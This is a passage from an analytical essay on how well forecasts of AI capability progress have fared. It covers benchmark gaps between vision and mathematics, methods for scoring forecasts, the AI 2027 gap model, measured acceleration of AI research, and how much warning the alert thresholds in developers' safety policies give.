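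Even on much simpler questions, perception is the weakest skill. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, most often a misjudged position or direction (31%) or a wrong count (23%).

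An AI model assigned those causes, and a second model put the visual share at 72%. Wrong answers should be somewhat concentrated on questions with pictures, since these make up 58% of the total. But the figures imply at least twice as many wrong answers per question with a picture as per question without one.

Extra reasoning did little to help with vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four versions and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, this score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In log-odds, the gains were 3.5 and 0.1. A model can use more reasoning to recheck a sum, but if it has miscounted the objects in an image, it probably goes on reasoning from the wrong number.

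#### What a single ability score would miss

By the same strict measure, two models that do equally well on text often differ on pictures, so one shared ability doesn't determine all scores.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.6% | 71.4% | 15 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% | 45 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40 | 1.7 |
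| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 21 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 19 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8 | 1.8 |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Terra on mathematics and algorithms but 23.5 points lower on vision. The small lead could be due to chance. A forecaster who predicted Hydrogen's vision score from its mathematics score would have guessed far too high.

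Shared ability still explains much of the pattern in these scores. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score of the 18 models in both columns, and the weakest models on vision were also weak on mathematics. But Epoch AI found a second factor that divides coding from vision, which suggests that perception is best treated as a partly separate skill.

Perception is a mixture of skills. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, solving 65.6% with three attempts per question. It solved 83.4% of the questions about telling similar things apart but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better at counting.

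Both benchmarks make models' vision look worse than it is. Su and colleagues removed questions that models reliably solved, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The scores are therefore better for comparing skills and models than for judging how often a model misreads an ordinary picture. The selection also makes comparisons between people and models unfair. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on the categories where models were most accurate, but the researchers had written every question to make models fail.

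Whether vision is catching up with mathematics depends on the company and on the scale used to measure the gap. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the gap shrank in both percentage points and log-odds. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, it shrank in percentage points but grew in log-odds. That growth is weak evidence of a widening gap, because a score of 98.3% on 40 sets of questions is close to the maximum, where a single failure would change the log-odds considerably.

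The reasoning experiment suggests that a forecast for visual work based on shared ability would be too early if companies spent a year mainly improving how models reason, because text scores and the shared ability estimate would rise. The forecast would be too late if companies instead trained heavily on pictures and screens. A forecaster can guard against both errors by tracking a perception test separately and recording how much reasoning the models used.

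## How forecasts of catch-up have turned out

Extrapolating METR's time horizons would have predicted almost exactly the month when a single model matched people on OSWorld. But the median forecast in 2021 for an olympiad gold medal was 18 years too late. Forecasters use different methods to predict such dates, and each method needs to be scored in its own way.

Some forecasters state a date or a probability. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

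Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold by 2025 score 0.95 on that question, and the experts who gave it 8.6% score 0.84. A single event is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Forecasts that give a 95% range for a date also have to be judged over many cases. About 95% of the ranges should contain the true date, and narrower ranges are more useful.

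Other forecasters extend a trend by formula. Their score is the size of the error, in points or months, and its direction. A forecast date is "too late" if the skill arrived before it and "too early" if after. Anyone can also backtest a formula without waiting, by fitting it to old results and predicting newer ones.

Finally, a forecaster may simply judge that a gap will not last, as Anthropic did about the gap between finding software flaws and exploiting them. That prediction looked right after a month, but because it had no date, it would have looked just as right if the gap had taken a year to close. Such a judgement can be proved wrong only if someone sets a measure and a deadline before the results come in.

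### Predicting particular skills from a general rating

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a formula to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents. They started from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns those choices into Elo ratings, like the ratings of chess players. The forecast had two steps:

rating = c · release date + d

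score = σ(e · rating + f)

The method fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models at each date, then uses an S-curve to convert a rating into a score on one particular test. Few models had scores on the agent tests, but nearly all the leading ones had ratings, so predicting scores from ratings lets a forecaster use much more data.

The researchers ran the backtest on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted the formula to the earliest group, predicted the next group's scores, and repeated this as they added groups. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. A rating based on the models' other benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but was available for fewer of the leading models. Some test periods lasted only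 two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The forecasts were for January 2026. One version assumed the researchers' own simple software set-up, and the other assumed the best public set-ups. The choice matters a lot, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best one. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench uses open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI has published the best scores as of the end of 2025.

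| Test and set-up | Forecast | Best score, end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 80.9% | 27 points too low |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | 82% | 27 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The two "simple" rows don't test the forecast fairly, because the outcomes come from whichever set-up worked best. For the other two percentages, the typical error is about 12 percentage points, not much worse than in the backtest.

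The forecast for RE-Bench was the least accurate. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the experts' level around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score was already about 0.6 when 2025 began, so the forecast allowed for very little progress, and METR had put little effort into elicitation when it produced the underlying scores. Models had passed the experts' level by the end of 2025, at least on the five of seven tasks that Epoch AI could use. The central date was therefore about a year too late. The true date fell inside the range, but a range almost eight years wide was likely to include it.

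The method predicted the gap between software work and hacking less accurately than it predicted either score. It implied that the SWE-bench score would be 21 points above the Cybench score, but Cybench finished one point ahead. The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, so the forecast of the gap was wrong by 22 points. The two tests aren't equally hard, so Cybench finishing ahead means little in itself, but a catch-up date depends on the gap between the scores.

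People made the same mistake in a survey by the AI Digest, where the median forecast among 421 people was 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI guesses that some ignored the existing trend on Cybench and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. But the median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench (1.1) and on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, where it was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

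### Dating a benchmark and adding the gaps

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. In a supporting analysis, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

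One of the forecasters' methods, "benchmarks and gaps", starts by estimating when AI would saturate RE-Bench, which they defined as a score of 1.5. They fitted an S-curve to past scores and estimated that this would happen in 2026. They then listed the ways real work is harder than the benchmark and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates.

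| Gap | What the AI must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several programs that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
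| Cost and speed | Working 30 times as fast, in large numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The published dates come from a simulation, so they can't be worked out from these totals alone. The simulation drew each gap from a wide range, sped up progress as AI began to help with research, and allowed for companies having better models than they release. Lifland's median date was December 2028, with an 80% range from December 2025 to some time after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

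Some of the gap estimates are based on data and others mostly on judgement. For feedback loops, Jurkovic looked for a time lag in METR's results. On untidy tasks of less than an hour, the best model in February 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time, a level that models had passed on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Jurkovic nevertheless estimated the gap at 3 months, less than half of the shorter measured lag, partly for the plausible reason that an AI that could already manage month-long projects would have crossed much of the gap on the way.

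#### Criticism and revisions

Critics objected that the ceiling of the S-curve was a guess. The forecasters agreed, but thought a guess was better than no curve. Critics also showed that the saturation dates did not fit the time-horizon trend. The forecasters had put the 80% horizon at 15 minutes in March 2025 and expected it to be about two and a half hours at saturation. At their doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would reach that length in 15 months, in mid-2026, but they estimated the saturation date separately, so the two dates could differ. They conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model.

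A broader objection is that people are bad at listing gaps in advance, and find new ones once a model has crossed the old ones. The "other" row is meant to allow for this. Lifland estimated it at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7, but no benchmark can show which estimate was closer.

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, mainly to better account for research getting harder as it advances. This delayed the median forecast by 15 months, to March 2030. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had forecast, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. AI Futures Project considers this grade arguably too harsh, because it was low partly due to a changed estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers. The scenario's writers had since lowered their estimate of that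 speed-up at the start of 2025, which made progress during the year look smaller against the original numbers.

The dates then moved back. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers during 2027. This milestone is harder than the superhuman coder.

None of these revisions tests the estimates for the individual gaps. Scores on RE-Bench had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, short of the 1.5 from which the gaps are counted. The later milestones are abilities with no specified test, so a forecaster may get the final date right only because errors in the individual gaps cancel out.

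### Who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by type of forecaster. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were among those that were too low. In August 2025 or later, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem,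 would be solved in about 2054, but this happened in September 2026.

Todd attributes much of this to two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the first is a rise of 0.7 and the second 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

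"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey got FrontierMath right for the end of 2025 and overestimated SWE-bench Verified. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP. The misses are also far from independent, because a single speed-up in AI progress would make every forecast based on the old trend too slow. Eighteen months of such forecasts are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to many.

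### What faster progress does to a date

Time horizons offer the simplest test of forecasts that extend a trend by formula. Understanding AI gives OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, a 50% horizon of 40 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues found, the best model fourteen months later would have had a horizon of a little under three hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 5.3 hours. At the seven-month rate, horizons would not have reached 12 hours until April 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the most recent one, gives nearly six hours, which is closer to METR's estimate but still too low.

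Progress has since accelerated again, at least at one company. METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

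Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

If all skills improve twice as fast, each one reaches a given threshold in half the time. A lagging skill that is on course to catch up with a leading one also does so in half the time, because doubling both slopes doubles the difference between them, but skills with parallel trends still never meet.

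But the speed-up may be uneven. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In the invented example from earlier, the leading skill gained 0.8 log-odds a year, the lagging skill gained 2.0, and they met after 2.3 years. If both rates double, they meet after 1.2 years. If only the leading skill's rate doubles, they meet after 6.9 years. A forecaster who knows only that the overall pace of AI progress has doubled therefore can't tell whether to move the date earlier or later.

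The acceleration that METR measured also came too late to explain the errors for January 2026, since only the last three months of 2025 fall within it. The arrival of reasoning models is a better explanation, because Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their formula almost entirely to earlier models and warned that it might be too conservative.

It could matter much more for forecasts made now. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, so the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Research on algorithms uses both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally:

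pace of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, working two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but METR (2026) had pointed out in May that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A line fitted to the past year will again give dates that are too late if better models keep raising the labour multiple, but it will forecast well if the pace settles at its new level.

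### How much warning an alert level gives

Developers' safety policies often set an alert below the level of ability they consider dangerous, to leave time for building safeguards. For a skill measured by time horizon:

warning time = log₂(dangerous horizon / alert horizon) × doubling time

If a developer sets the alert at a quarter of the dangerous horizon, it gives two doublings of warning. That is nearly 14 months at the doubling time of 207 days, but less than nine at METR's more recent 131 days, and about four if the pace of progress then doubles. A developer who chose the alert level in early 2025 and never moved it would have lost over a third of the warning time.

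Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes an alert for the pace of progress. According to Cotra, it is triggered if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Because expected progress counts, a good forecast could trigger the alert before the speedup happens.

In practice, the alert came late or only just in time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models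 were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, its amended filing said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Public statements had gone from "not yet" to "met" in about three months. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the announcement came nearly four months late. The measurement's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, was too wide for anyone to identify the month in which the true figure passed two.

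Outside forecasts provided even less warning. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The model may have been less wrong than this suggests, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3-fold.

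OpenAI's 2023 safety framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters estimated the chance that three of those grades would rise during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would move from low to medium, 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that biological, chemical and similar weapons would move from medium to high. All three grades rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The least accurate was the forecast for weapons, the most serious of the three.

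### The record so far

Some of the dates below were never published as such. Those marked "implied" come from applying a forecaster's doubling time or estimated lag.

| Made | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Women's marathon record level with men's in 1998 (Whipp and Ward) | Still behind in 2019 | Too early |
| July 2021 | Olympiad gold in 2043 (median forecast) | July 2025 | 18 years too late |
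| 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 | Too low |
| July 2024 | Olympiad gold in 2026 (median forecast) | July 2025 | One year too late |
| December 2024 | Major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 | About 28 years too late |
| February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified at 87% in January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
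| February 2025 | Cybench at 66% in January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 82% | 16 points too low |
| February 2025 | Expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | By end of 2025 | About a year too late |
| Early 2025 | 12-hour time horizon in April 2027 (Kwa and colleagues, implied) | February 2026 | 14 months too late |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in December 2028 (Lifland) | Revised to March 2030 | Open |
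| July 2025 | Screen work at the mid-2025 level of software work in spring to autumn 2027 (METR, implied) | Perhaps September 2026 | Half a year to a year too late |
| 2025 | OSWorld above 85% by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | July 2026 | About seven months too early |
| August 2025 or later | FrontierMath at 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| November 2025 | Eight-hour cyber tasks at the end of 2028 (AISI, implied) | Before mid-2026 | Over two years too late |
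| March 2026 | Gap between finding and exploiting flaws unlikely to last very long (Anthropic) | Exploit success rose from 0.8% to 72.4% by April | No date to score |
| May 2026 | Mythos-level models widely available between November 2026 and May 2027 (Cheng and colleagues) | Filtered version released in June 2026 | Open for the unfiltered skill |

Of the AI forecasts that have resolved and can be scored, ten predicted too little progress and two predicted too much. Three of the ten concern the same gold medal, and most of the others failed to predict the same acceleration. Among the dated forecasts in the table, only the marathon one predicts that one trend will meet another. The rest predict when a skill will reach a fixed level, which is easier.

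The table also over-represents forecasts that someone found worth writing about, and selective memory adds to this bias. The jump from two Firefox exploits to 181 is easy to remember, but few people remember that working on a screen stayed roughly as far behind software work as it had been a year earlier. Suppose forecasters predict 100 times that a gap will close within a year, and 30 gaps do. If people remember 80% of the gaps that closed and 20% of those that didn't, they will recall 24 successes and 14 failures, and conclude that such predictions come true 63% of the time instead of 30%.

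The remedy is to write forecasts down in advance and grade every one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. Of its 69 predictions for the years to 2026, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Its writers grade their own predictions, and the 48% success rate could reflect bold predictions or poor judgement. But the published record includes the failures. Nobody has kept a comparable record for pairs of AI skills.
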